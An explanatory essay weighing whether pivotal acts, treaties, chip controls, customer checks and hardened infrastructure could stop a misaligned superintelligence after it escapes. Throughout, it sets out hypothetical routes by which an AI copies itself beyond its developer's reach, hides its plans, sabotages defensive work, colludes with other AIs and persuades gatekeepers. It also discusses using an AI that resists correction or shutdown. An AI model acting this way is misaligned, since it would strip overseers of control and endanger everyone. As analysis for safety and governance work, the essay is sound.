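# Whether regulation, treaties and coordination can still help once a misaligned superintelligence is loose

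## What pivotal acts and pivotal processes are, and what changes once a misaligned AI is loose

Pivotal acts and pivotal processes are two proposed ways to move the world off a path toward a catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence. A pivotal act is a single action by one actor, such as a company or a government. A pivotal process brings about a change of the same size through many steps by many actors, such as laws, treaties, security standards and shared infrastructure. Writers on AI safety usually discuss both as ways to stop anyone from building a dangerous AI. The problem is harder if prevention fails and such an AI is already running where its developer cannot switch it off. People disagree about whether regulation, treaties and coordination between states could still accomplish anything at that stage, and much of the disagreement is about how much time people would have.

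A misaligned AI pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Developers train modern AI systems on data and feedback instead of programming their behaviour directly, so they cannot fully predict how the systems will behave. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) describes two ways training can produce misalignment. Sometimes the training goal is a poor substitute for the real one. In one experiment, human feedback made a system better at convincing people that its answers were correct, but didn't make the answers more accurate. Sometimes the system learns the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent went to the old place.

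Those faults are harmless in a toy, but the same kind of fault would be worrying in a superintelligence, an AI that far outperforms the best humans at nearly every cognitive task, including strategy and research. A system good enough at AI research could improve its own design or build a more capable successor, then use the gain to make the next improvement faster. This is called self-improvement.

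An AI escapes when it starts running where its developer can no longer stop it by ordinary means, for instance because it has copied itself onto servers it has rented or hacked. Until then the developer can revoke a password or cut the power to a building, but afterwards somebody has to find the copies and persuade or compel the machines' owners to shut them down.

### One actor or many

The term "pivotal act" comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, who gives his best-known account of it in *AGI Ruin* (2022). (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is an AI with roughly the breadth of human ability or more.) GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, are everywhere, and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. He therefore reckons that two years after the leading developer is able to destroy the world, five others will be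 able to as well, and that the leaders can only delay this by holding back. He concludes that whoever first has an AGI that does what they want must use it for a pivotal act, something big enough to stop everyone else from building one that does not.

His usual example is "burn all GPUs", which he does not recommend and calls a mild overestimate of the power such an act would need. He chose it because he wanted an example he could disown, since every pivotal act he knows of is outside what people will discuss politely. He also uses it to test other people's proposals, by asking whether their method could align a system powerful enough to shut down all the GPUs in the world. He thinks there is no gentle alternative, because any AI powerful enough to stop a rival project would also be dangerous.

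In this scenario, no misaligned AI is loose yet, and the pivotal act targets other people's AI projects to prevent one from getting loose.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch accepts that humanity needs a change of this size but objects to getting all of it from one actor. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) he argues that the plan does damage long before anyone carries it out. A laboratory that means to shut down its rivals by force has to hire people who can live with a hostile stance towards the rest of the world. Other institutions will not trust it, its own staff will start to distrust each other as it grows, and once it has a powerful technology it will be under pressure to use it before competitors can defend themselves. Competitors who learn of the plan will be afraid and will race harder. Critch also objects that the case for the act assumes the laboratory must do the job itself, when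 it could show its alarming new capabilities to influential outsiders and let them help to regulate the technology.

Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (June 2022) distinguishes a pivotal outcome, the changed world, from the way people reach it. In a pivotal act, a single institution imposes the outcome. Critch calls the alternative a pivotal process, in which several states and companies each put a different part in place. He does not predict that humanity will manage this, but he thinks it is safer because it can go piece by piece without changing the whole world at once. He also thinks it is easier, even though coordination takes work, because nobody alarms others by trying to remake the world alone and no laboratory has to hire people who think like villains.

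Critch's example is an "AI immune system". The whole internet, including satellites and household devices, would become much more secure. A distributed network of devices would also physically shut down any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI, by emitting electromagnetic pulses, which wreck electronics. One group might design the emitters while others install them in their own jurisdictions. Critch asks readers to assume that this would be enough, and admits that the idea needs a lot more detail before it would be.

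Yudkowsky replied by asking what "way more secure" meant, and whether superhuman AIs would have to rewrite the world's software so that nobody could hack it, even through physical quirks of memory chips. He also asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer on Earth, and what would happen to a country that refused. He suggested that the honest description was a global dictatorship, and said that he talks about burning GPUs to be frank about how frightening such measures are. In his view, Critch's version sounded milder only because it was vague. A commenter with a background in hardware and software systems added that, as far as he knew, non-nuclear pulse devices still depend on explosives, so the network would amount to missiles on a trigger. He asked what it would do if the rogue AI seemed to be in China or Russia and the launcher was in the United States.

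Yudkowsky seems to be right about the finished product. A network that can destroy computers anywhere, on suspicion, is drastic whether one laboratory or forty governments build it. But this doesn't answer Critch's other argument, about how laboratories and armies behave towards each other during the years of building, where the number of builders matters a good deal.

Both proposals also lack detail on enforcement. One commenter on Critch's earlier post pointed out that governments have not banned gain-of-function research, which makes germs more dangerous, although the danger is much easier to see and there is far less money in it. Another asked what the successful laboratory would do the day after it melts the GPUs, when every government would treat it as an enemy and rebuild the chip factories. The laboratory would have to be able to defeat all their armies or become the government itself.

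Neither man dwelt on the timing of the immune system, though that timing matters most once prevention has failed. States and companies would take years to build it, and it would then sit idle until a rogue AI appeared. In the earlier post, Critch had explicitly supported developing hardware-destroying tools for emergencies such as an AGI that has "leaked onto the internet", so long as the AGI laboratories were not the ones planning to build them. A pivotal process can therefore include responses to an escape as well as prevention, but in his example the builders must finish the tools before the escape.

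### Losing control, and losing it for good

Prevention works by influencing people, as when an inspector visits a company or a court fines it. Once an AI has escaped, the law can affect it only through the people whose machines, electricity and money it uses. The AI may also work against the response. Bengio and colleagues list several abilities an AI would need for a loss of control, including evading oversight, carrying out long-term plans and preventing others from taking countermeasures.

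They define loss of control as a situation in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is "extremely costly or impossible". They add that experts disagree widely about how likely this is, and that some consider it implausible.

The second half of the definition is new. An earlier edition of the same report used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control", according to *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still uses nearly the same words. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is broader. It covers any risk from people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, which could happen inside a single laboratory.

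The change of wording matters because "no clear path" lumps together disasters that people could reverse, though with terrible losses, and disasters that they could not reverse at all. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) bases its scheme on this difference. Where recovery is extremely costly, governments need a plan for containing the AI, removing the threat and rebuilding. Where recovery is impossible, a response plan is useless, and governments can only invest beforehand to make recovery possible, even if still extremely costly. Gruetzemacher gives the example of fitting energy infrastructure with physical shutdown controls that people operate by hand. In his usage, recovery can count as impossible even if humanity survives, because people might live on indefinitely without deciding anything important.

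He also distinguishes adversarial loss of control, where an AI deliberately undermines human efforts, from accidental kinds, such as people slowly becoming too dependent on automated systems. An escaped, misaligned superintelligence is the adversarial kind.

Gruetzemacher separates scenarios in which stopping the AI is costly from those in which it is impossible. Stopping it can also go from costly to impossible within a single scenario. The moment this happens is the point of no return, after which no human action could stop the AI, whether or not anyone has noticed. In *The date of AI Takeover*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo defines it a little more broadly, as the day when people who work to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. He argues that this is the day that matters, rather than the day of any visible takeover, and that it might come years before the familiar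 milestones. People could also lose influence gradually, in which case a single date is only an approximation, though still useful for thinking about an emergency.

### The time budget

After an escape, people have to do three things before the point of no return. Somebody has to notice that an AI is loose, those with the authority have to agree on what to do, and then somebody has to do it. If each step waits for the one before, a response can succeed only if

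*time to notice + time to agree + time to act < time from escape to the point of no return.*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that it takes 5 days to notice the problem, 60 days for governments to agree on a response and 10 days to carry it out, for a total of 75 days. If the AI passes the point of no return on day 40, the response comes 35 days too late. Now suppose the same governments had settled years earlier who may order a shutdown and on what evidence, so that agreement takes only 5 days. The total drops to 20 days, and the response arrives in time. The 75-day response would also succeed if older security rules kept the AI away from the computing power it needs, delaying the point of no return to day 90.

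So slow measures can help in two ways. If taken early, they shorten the left side because the meetings have already happened. They can also lengthen the right side if they deny the AI resources. A law that takes a year to pass can do this as well as a faster measure if legislators passed it long before the escape. If they start work on it the day of the escape, it can help only if the window is longer than a year.

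In practice the terms affect one another. The commenter who raised the missile problem wanted a human to review every alert before the system acted. That is sensible if a false alarm means an explosion, but the review takes time. An automatic trigger would save that time but sometimes destroy the wrong computers. Partial measures can also allow time for complete ones, since cutting off some of the AI's data centres in the first week may postpone the point of no return and leave longer to argue about the rest.

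Another participant in the same discussion pointed out that an AI might shield its computers, or gather decisive resources, while it still looked like an ordinary AI project. The point of no return would then come before the escape, so the right side of the inequality would be zero or less, and no response after the escape could be fast enough. People in a crisis might have no way to tell whether it was already too late or they still had months.

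Three views follow from different guesses about these quantities. The first, which is close to Yudkowsky's, is that the window would be so short that only fast and decisive action could work, and anything negotiated after the escape would come too late. The second is that the AI would still depend for some time on data centres, power stations and factories that people run, so people could still have some leverage over it through slower processes. The third is that slow agreement has to come first, for example on circuit breakers (shutdown mechanisms that trigger without a fresh political decision), because without it nobody will be able to act fast when the time comes. A person can hold more than one of these views. Gruetzemacher, for instance, thinks that containment should target the infrastructure an AI depends on, which is partly why he wants governments to prepare now.

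## The case that only fast, decisive action can work

People who think that only fast, decisive action could work start from the gap between a superintelligence and the institutions that would have to respond to it. Nobody has written a standard version of the argument, but its parts recur in the work of Yudkowsky and several others. It runs roughly as follows:

1. The AI thinks and copies itself much faster than institutions deliberate.
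2. It hides what it is doing until it can win.
3. It adapts to each countermeasure that people try.
4. Attack is easier than defence.
5. So any response that needs broad agreement arrives too late.

Each of these claims gives a different reason why people could run out of time. Speed and easy attack bring the point of no return closer. Secrecy delays detection. Adaptation means people have to agree and act several times, because the AI may find a way round one measure before they finish putting it in place.

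### Speed and secrecy

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky cites AlphaZero, a game-playing program that surpassed all human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself. He concludes that AI progress won't necessarily be slow enough for people to react. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), his book with Nate Soares, adds that the switches in a computer chip flip far faster than neurons fire. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of the book, reports that Yudkowsky and Soares expect that machines could in principle think thousands of times faster than people and copy themselves in minutes.

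Suppose a misaligned superintelligence thinks a thousand times faster than a human. While governments spend 60 days negotiating, each copy of it can do as much thinking as a person would in 60,000 days, or about 164 years.

But that figure overstates the AI's head start. AlphaZero could play its games inside a computer, whereas an AI that wants a new weapon has to test materials and build things, which takes time however fast it thinks. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that such an AI would get more out of existing data, design around whatever it was unsure of, and use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. Kraus accepts that the gains could be very large, but doubts that inventing something like microscopic self-replicating factories would be easy, especially for an AI only moderately better than people.

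Yudkowsky's argument also requires the physical work to go quickly, and in *AGI Ruin* he argues that it would. In his example, an AI emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order, then pays or persuades somebody to mix the proteins. The mixture forms a tiny factory, which builds more advanced machines. He thinks a superintelligence could do at least this much. If he is right, the AI would soon stop needing human industry, and people would lose one of their main ways of putting pressure on it.

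A misaligned AI has a good reason to hide its plans and behave well until it expects to be able to win. In *Can we just pull the plug?*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that its operators might discover an escape attempt only after the AI already had code running elsewhere, perhaps in a data centre in a rogue state or as smaller copies on stolen computers.

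However, *AI offense-defense balance in a multipolar world* lists reasons why a weaker misaligned AI might act early instead of waiting. If it expects its developer to delete it, even a poor chance of success is better than none. It might also overestimate its chances, or have a smaller goal than control of the world. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom the essay quotes, makes a similar point about models that know their developers will replace them within months. An AI that is confident of winning later is therefore more likely to stay hidden than one that is running out of time.

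### Adaptation, attack and defence

It is hard to counter a method that nobody understands. Yudkowsky gives the example of sending the design for an air conditioner back to the thirteenth century. People there could study every part and still not understand why cold air came out, because the machine relies on physical laws they didn't know. He expects a superintelligence to beat people by methods they wouldn't understand even if they saw the plan. The book compares the conflict to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army. These analogies show what a very large gap in ability would do, but they don't show that the gap would be that large when the superintelligence escaped.

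Adaptation is also a worry because institutions do much of their work in public. Legislatures publish their bills, and a draft treaty between forty governments would pass through thousands of email accounts. An AI that is good at hacking could read the plan to seize its data centres and act before anybody voted on it. A small team can keep a secret more easily, which is one of the better arguments for letting a single actor respond.

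Seth Herd (2024) observes in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* that it is harder to stop explosions than to set them off. His examples of how an AI might take over include drone strikes on rival data centres and faked messages that start a nuclear war. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that a purely defensive strategy has to work in every relevant domain, since an attacker needs only one gap. The paper is pessimistic about such a strategy because some future technologies may be much easier to turn into weapons than to defend against.

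The evidence that attackers have a general advantage is thin, though. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study suggesting that attackers currently have the edge in biosecurity, but it treats how to tilt the balance towards safety as an open question. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) doubts that anyone could usefully define a single offense-defense balance even for cyber conflict, because people use the term to mean the likelihood of attack, the amount of damage, the difficulty of the work and several other things.

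If destroying things is easier than protecting them, an escaped AI is vulnerable too, because it has to protect the computers it runs on. Easy attack favours the AI only if it has less to lose than people do, or if people can't find what it has.

### Why well-behaved AIs might not be enough

By the time a misaligned AI escapes, people may have powerful, well-behaved AIs that they could try to use for defence. In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022), AGI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gives four reasons why this would fail in many scenarios.

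Defenders using a good AGI against bad ones would face several obstacles. One is the imbalance between attack and defence. Another is that people may not trust even a good AGI enough to let it act freely. An AI that needs its owners' permission to enter a stranger's network will lose ground to one that acts without permission. Limited resources would also hold the defenders back. Finally, besides fighting bad AGIs, they would need to prevent new ones from being built, which means interfering with companies and hobbyists who have not harmed anyone yet.

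Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve these problems. Each might fall short for a different reason. Better security closes only some routes of attack. Governments can agree with one another and still be afraid to let their AIs loose. A more resilient society would recover better from an attack but would still face the attacker.

He thinks that the only feasible path may involve one of three extreme measures:

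- People could forcibly prevent anyone from creating an AGI.
- They could rely on a friendly AGI that is not corrigible, meaning that it doesn't let people correct it or switch it off. Such an AI could defend them without waiting for permission.
- After an AGI had caused a catastrophe, they could build a massive system of defence against all AGIs.

Byrnes doesn't expect any of this to be easy. Nobody knows how to build an AGI that is both safe and strong enough, responsible people would be reluctant to use one aggressively, and a mistake in carrying out the plan could be disastrous. The danger of a mistake is clearest with an incorrigible AI, because if its builders got its goals slightly wrong, they would have created a second AI they couldn't stop.

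His argument is a weaker case against slow processes than it first looks. One actor might impose a worldwide ban or defence system by force, but keeping either in place for decades would probably take many governments. People would also have to build the defence system after a catastrophe, so this option assumes that the AI responsible did not win outright and left them able to build it.

### Winning by numbers

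Holden Karnofsky reaches a similarly alarming conclusion in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) without assuming that the AIs are smarter than people. He imagines a system that can do anything a person can do when working remotely from a computer, and asks how many copies its developer could run.

He bases his estimate on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, and assumes that such a system arrives around 2036. Training it takes about 10³⁰ arithmetical operations, and running one copy takes about 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computers that trained it could therefore supply

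*10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds of running time,*

or roughly 300 million years. That is enough to run several hundred million copies for a year each. It would be more than a hundred times the personnel of the American armed forces, including reserves, and something like 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The AIs could then earn money, rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one.

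The inputs are guesses, but the conclusion holds even if they are far off. If each copy cost ten times as much to run, there would still be about 30 million. Whether so many AIs would work together against people matters more. Karnofsky assumes they would, because he is only asking what would happen next. He also uses this assumption to reject the idea that AIs owned by different companies and governments would keep each other in check, since dividing them among many owners would not help if they all sided with each other against people.

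Karnofsky admits that if everybody realised what these AIs were doing, people could attack or shut down the few places where most of the servers are. The AIs would therefore need what he calls a headquarters, property where they could run servers and factories safely. They might recruit people to rent it for them, or fool a company into thinking that its servers were doing ordinary work. Keeping the number of AIs small would not remove the danger. A single AI could hack a few servers, make some copies of itself and have human allies rent the rest, and the operation might look like a trading firm to anyone watching.

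He expects some warning signs, but compares the situation to a civil war, in which people can quickly go from grumbling to fighting once they think they can win.

This is a good argument that a disaster doesn't require superintelligence, but it is less convincing as an argument that only fast action could work. Karnofsky's AIs have to raise money, find property and recruit helpers before they are safe, and each step takes time and involves people who might notice something odd.

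### Whether fast action would work either

Even if all five steps are right, they show only that slow responses fail. They don't show that fast ones succeed.

Suppose, as before, that noticing the AI takes 5 days, agreement between governments takes 60 and carrying out the response takes 10. A government that acts alone can skip the negotiations and finish on day 15, while governments that negotiate finish on day 75. Both are too late if the point of no return is day 7, and both are in time if it is day 100. Fast action works and slow action doesn't only if the point of no return falls between day 15 and day 75.

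An AI that gets 164 years of thinking during a 60-day negotiation would still get about 41 years if a government acted alone and finished on day 15. The argument doesn't show that the point of no return falls between day 15 and day 60. An AI that can act in secret, adapt and attack easily would also be a problem for soldiers as well as diplomats.

Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Will there be warning shots?*, another part of the book's supplement, that once a rogue superintelligence is an opponent, "humanity has essentially already lost". Citing them in support of a swift strike after an escape would therefore be a mistake. The pivotal act in *AGI Ruin* also takes place before the AIs that need stopping are built.

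*AGI Ruin* gives another reason to doubt that fast action would be enough. Yudkowsky argues that there are no weak pivotal acts, meaning that an AI too weak to be dangerous could not stop every other dangerous project. If weak tools were enough, he says, people could stop those projects today without waiting for AI. Since people can't, they would need an AI that can work out things beyond them, and such an AI is dangerous unless its builders have already made it safe. He was writing about stopping rival laboratories, but stopping a superintelligence that is already loose looks at least as hard. On his premises, a decisive response would probably need an equally powerful AI that people could trust.

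Yudkowsky says that people could solve the problem of controlling a powerful AI if they had a hundred years and unlimited attempts. He worries that they may get only one attempt with an AI strong enough to kill them.

Yudkowsky and Soares think neither a treaty nor an army could help once a superintelligence has escaped, so they want a treaty before then, even though that looks slow. According to Kraus, their book calls for an international treaty under which governments would monitor most high-performance AI chips and shut down any research that could lead to superintelligence. This would be a pivotal process in Critch's sense.

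### Is the claim true by definition?

The claim that "a slow response could not stop a superintelligence" is true by definition if a superintelligence is a system that can already defeat any human response. But under that definition fast responses fail too, and the claim is not evidence about how AIs or governments behave.

The book avoids this by defining superintelligence as an AI that exceeds every human at almost every mental task, which leaves open whether such an AI could win a war. Kraus stresses the difference between intelligence and power. A very clever AI might still fail to steal a copy of itself from a company with good security, or to start a pandemic if biological laboratories were more careful. It might also have to deal with billions of other capable AIs, some of them on the human side.

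The supplement is less careful. In *Will there be warning shots?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that the kind of AI that can become superintelligent and kill every human wouldn't make clumsy mistakes that let a few heroes shut it down at the last second. This is hard to deny, mostly because the description already includes the ability to kill every human. The claim leaves open how long an escaped AI would take to become that capable, and how many mistakes it might make before then.

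The disagreement is therefore mainly about the period before the AI can win. Kraus asks why Yudkowsky and Soares expect a sharp divide between AIs weak enough to study safely and AIs too powerful to stop. He suggests they may be assuming a sudden jump, like the one from chimpanzee to human intelligence, and says such a jump is far from certain.

The same dispute came up in the discussion of *The Problem*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. One critic, who takes the danger seriously, thought the essay relied on a very fast jump from human-level AI to superintelligence. If several years separated the two, he argued, superintelligence would arrive in a world that had already lived with human-level AIs. He guessed, without offering a calculation, that a three-year gap would make an AI takeover about a third as likely.

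A defender of the essay answered by comparing AI to a growing dragon. People might gain a lot of experience with a baby dragon, but they will find out whether their methods work on an adult only once it can burn down the city. This is true even if it takes a decade rather than a day to grow up. He also imagined that two dozen things change between the safe stage and the dangerous one. People might see early signs of twelve and correctly foresee another six, but they would be unprepared for the remaining six.

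The critic replied that earlier experience can still be useful after conditions change. For example, a machine built in America usually works in Australia. To show that a safety method will fail, one has to say which change would break it.

That argument was about how to make AI safe, but emergency plans have the same difficulty. Governments could rehearse with weaker AIs, but this wouldn't test their plans against one that could beat them. The critic's answer also applies, because a rehearsal can teach people things that would still be true with a stronger AI, such as who has the authority to shut down a data centre.

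### Whether anyone would notice the time they had

Yudkowsky and Soares also reply that people might not notice this period or might not understand what they were seeing. In *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, they compare AI developers to the company that ran the *Titan* submersible. The company had fitted sensors to the hull to warn of damage. In July 2022, after passengers heard a loud bang, the sensors recorded a lasting change in the strain on the hull. Nobody at the company recognised the emergency, and the dives continued. The vessel imploded in June 2023, killing everyone on board.

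The analogy works best for warnings that people can measure but can't interpret. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is true of AI research, because nobody has a good theory of how an AI's aims will change as it becomes more capable. In *Will there be warning shots?*, they add that a visible disaster would probably come from a much less capable AI, and that people might draw the wrong lesson from it. If terrorists used an AI to make a biological weapon, for instance, AI companies might say the world needed better AI to defend against pandemics. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* also concludes that there may never be a warning that produces an adequate response.

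Kraus finds it hard to believe that society would reach superintelligence without noticing the danger. In the book's story, a rogue AI carries out advanced cyberattacks and starts a plague, and nobody suspects an autonomous AI. He thinks this lack of suspicion is already unrealistic, and would be more so after society had lived with powerful systems for years.

A hidden period would also have different consequences from a short one. If the AI spends two years quietly gathering money and computers, governments won't hold an emergency summit, because they won't know there is an emergency. But security rules and checks on who rents large numbers of chips could still get in its way if they were already in force. If the whole period lasts only a few days, even an immediate alarm won't leave time to design a new response, and a government acting alone would also have to rely on whatever it had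 prepared.

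## The case that slow processes keep some leverage

People who think slow processes would keep some leverage argue that an escaped AI, however clever, would still need chips, a building to house them and electricity. Until it could make its own chips and generate its own power, it would have to buy, rent or steal them, and most of their owners already answer to regulators, banks and courts. A utility or a customs office could therefore get in the AI's way without being nearly as clever.

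The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a broad version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Like Kraus, they distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. They argue that a more capable AI leads to a loss of control only if it first gains more power. They would therefore try to stop capable AIs from gaining power, using ordinary engineering methods such as monitoring and giving each system only the access it needs. People who fear superintelligence tend to assume that capable AIs will become powerful, so they try to give them the right goals instead.

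They also expect AI to change the economy over decades. Electric power took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity figures because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because safety limited how fast developers could expand testing on real roads, while AlphaZero mastered its games in hours. If gaining power in the physical world is slow for everybody, it might be slow for an escaped AI too.

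That last step is doubtful. Many of these delays come from caution, regulation and habit, which would not hold back an AI that ignores the law. Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the idea of a sudden takeoff and think superintelligence, as people usually describe it, is incoherent. They mainly argue that the emergency won't happen. If we suppose that it has happened, we can still use their distinction between intelligence and power, but we can't rely on their timetable.

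### Five survival dependencies

Gruetzemacher is more specific about what an escaped AI would need. He calls these things survival dependencies and names at least five, roughly in order of how much damage people would do by shutting them down:

- data centres
- communication networks
- autonomous robots
- production, meaning factories and the like
- power generation and distribution

He thinks an advanced AI would need all five to operate globally, but only some of them to survive in one place or region. He doesn't say which, but that probably depends on how long the AI has to last. It needs computers and electricity to run for a week. To run for ten years, it also needs factories to make replacement parts, and robots to do the repairs if no people will work for it. It could run without a network, but then it couldn't do much to the outside world.

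Taking away one of the five could therefore end an AI's global operation but leave some copies running. Gruetzemacher accepts this because he defines containment only as stopping the AI from operating freely. He worries more that the AI may have moved to systems the authorities can't reach, such as home computers. The authorities might also be unable to tell which systems it was using, and have to shut down infrastructure indiscriminately.

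### What each process could do

In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) list 35 measures that governments could use to halt dangerous AI work, and grade how ready the technology is for each. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and take the danger of superintelligence seriously. They point out that once somebody has trained a dangerous AI, limits on training matter less, and governments have to control the computers that can run it.

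Regulators could restrict the sale and rental of advanced chips. The AI would keep the chips it already had, so this would only slow it, but the delay could matter a good deal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an escaped AI would normally double its computing power every month, and that restrictions stretch this to every six months. After ten months it would have about 3 times its original computing power instead of about 1,000 times. The restrictions would help less if the AI found ways to do more with the same chips.

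A treaty could even stop the AI outright, through inspections and a coordinated shutdown, if every copy were in a known data centre and every government took part. If some copies were elsewhere, or one country refused, it would only slow the AI. Barnett and colleagues think governments already have the technology to inspect data centres and to verify from satellite images and electricity use that a chip factory has closed. Monitoring home computers is much further off, so a treaty could be enforced at large data centres long before it could be enforced against a copy spread across gaming PCs.

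One of their plans, called "Last-minute Wake-up", is for a world in which leaders do little until AI is very advanced and has caused substantial harm. Governments would first use fast measures to deal with the acute emergency, then set up worldwide monitoring of computing power. The treaty would keep the danger from coming back. They warn, though, that regulating a dangerous AI after its release would take much more invasive measures and might be impossible.

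Banks and cloud companies could verify their customers' identities. Banks already do this to catch money launderers, so they wouldn't need a new institution or a summit. Barnett and colleagues think that checks by cloud, finance and online work platforms would make it harder for a rogue AI to spread, but that tracing every copy might be impossible. An AI with human helpers could use their names and bank accounts. Customer checks would slow it and might expose some copies, but they wouldn't stop it.

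Utilities could separate their critical systems from the internet and from each other. This would make it harder for the AI to take over the electricity supply or threaten to cut it off, and it would leave people able to cut the AI's own power. Separation alone wouldn't stop the AI, because a copy in a rented data centre can run whether or not the local waterworks is online.

Most of these measures would give people more time, and customer checks might also help them notice the AI sooner. Some measures could start much faster than others. A bank can freeze an account in an afternoon under its existing rules, but a government that has never tracked chips would first have to find out who owns them.

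### Limits that no intelligence can get round

All this assumes that the AI can't hack or talk its way past every obstacle. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?* (2025), Michael Vermeer and Chad Heitzenrater of RAND, an American research organisation, suggest that people could build obstacles that would hold. A superintelligence would still have to obey the laws of physics and mathematics, so engineers could base defences on problems that no computer can solve in a reasonable time, on information the AI doesn't have, and on things it can't physically reach. Vermeer and Heitzenrater offer this as a hypothesis and don't claim that any defence would be perfect.

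In their example, Alice wants to send Bob a secret message and an AI called AIvan wants to read it. As AIvan becomes more capable, Alice and Bob add more protection. They move the key off networked computers, shield their equipment against stray radio signals and switch to encryption that should resist quantum computers. Finally, they use a one-time pad, a random string of 0s and 1s that is as long as the message and that they use only once.

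To encrypt each digit *m* of the message, Alice adds the matching digit *k* of the pad and sends the result *c*, counting 1 + 1 as 0:

*c = m + k (mod 2).*

Suppose AIvan intercepts a 1. The message digit could be 1 and the pad digit 0, or the message digit could be 0 and the pad digit 1. Since Alice chose the pad digit at random, the intercepted digit gives AIvan no reason to favour either answer. In symbols,

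*P(m | c) = P(m),*

so AIvan knows as much about the message after seeing the code as it did before. Thinking harder wouldn't help.

AIvan could still try to steal the pad or persuade Alice to hand it over. Vermeer and Heitzenrater reply that persuasion can fail and may expose the AI, and that systems can require several people to approve anything important. If an AI must fool three people and has a 10 per cent chance with each, its chance of success is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent. But this holds only if the three decide independently. A good forgery of an order from their boss might fool all of them at once, and if it didn't, the AI could try the same thing elsewhere.

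One published criticism is that many of these safeguards have already failed against human attackers. The Stuxnet worm damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges even though their control systems were not on the internet. Shielding and encryption are no use if the AI can persuade somebody inside to help it. In his "AI box" experiments, Yudkowsky played a confined AI trying to talk a human gatekeeper into releasing it, and he often succeeded, but not always.

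The same critic doubts that anyone could protect enough of the world. An AI might need to kill only 1 per cent of the population to frighten everyone else into submission, and it could try to do so through nuclear weapons, poisoned water, hacked cars or something nobody has thought of. People would have to guard against all of these, keep testing their work, and finish before the AI arrived. The critic grants that such defences would have a large advantage if they worked, because they would protect people from a dangerous AI no matter who built it.

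These are good objections to the hope that people could make themselves safe this way, but they do less to weaken the claim that hard limits would give people more time. Each layer takes the attacker time or effort to get past and gives the defenders another chance to notice it. Gruetzemacher applies the idea to robots, which would have built-in hardware that stopped them working unless a system under human control kept renewing their authorisation. An AI that captured such a robot could use it only until the authorisation ran out, unless it also found a way round the hardware.

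### Whether defences would keep up

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues that defences would improve along with AI. His *My response to AI 2027* (2025) answers a scenario by Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In the scenario's worse ending, an AI that has won the trust of governments kills almost everybody in mid-2030 with biological weapons that have spread unnoticed through the major cities. Buterin objects that the AI gains godlike powers while everyone else's defences barely change, even though the scenario has cures for cancer and ageing by 2029.

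For biological weapons, Buterin guesses that better ventilation and ultraviolet light could cut the spread of airborne diseases by a factor of 4, instant tests by a factor of 3 because infected people would stay at home, and a modest boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together, these would cut the spread by a factor of 4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18. If each person with a disease as contagious as measles would normally infect about 15 others, each would now infect about 15 ÷ 18, or 0.8, and the outbreak would die out. The calculation assumes that almost everyone has the equipment and that the three measures don't overlap. An AI that knew about these measures would also choose its weapons to get around them, and Buterin admits that his figures don't cover tiny killer drones.

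He thinks people could deter an AI without being sure of winning, because an AI already in a strong position might not risk an attack that would probably fail at least in part. This only works, he says, if local authorities that the AI doesn't control run physical security, the AI can't hack all their defences at once, and it doesn't have so much influence over public opinion that nobody wants to defend themselves.

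Buterin also supports a treaty on the most advanced hardware. The technology that protects chips from hackers would help inspectors verify compliance. He worries that armed forces would demand an exemption, and he considers military and related projects the main source of danger. He would generally rather make everybody harder to attack than give one authority the power to hunt for threats, because an AI could take over that authority and use it.

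Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, replied that in his scenario nobody finds out how to make an AI loyal, so there are no loyal AIs to design these defences. The researcher Abram Demski added that the leading AIs are all on the same side, and could do a poor job on whichever defence would stop them. Tom Davidson, another participant, thought people might catch them doing this. A company could ask its AI for the 50 best defensive projects, ask human experts for theirs, and see whether the AI had left out any good ideas. Kokotajlo doubted this would settle anything, because outside experts could already name many reforms that OpenAI should make but hasn't, and few people treat those omissions as proof of bad intentions.

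They also disagreed about how much a lead would matter. Kokotajlo feared that well-behaved AIs six months behind a misaligned one would lose. Davidson thought six months would make little difference, since both sides would need years to build large amounts of physical infrastructure. This is close to the main dispute over slow processes, because people would have time to build too if the AI had to build at roughly human speed.

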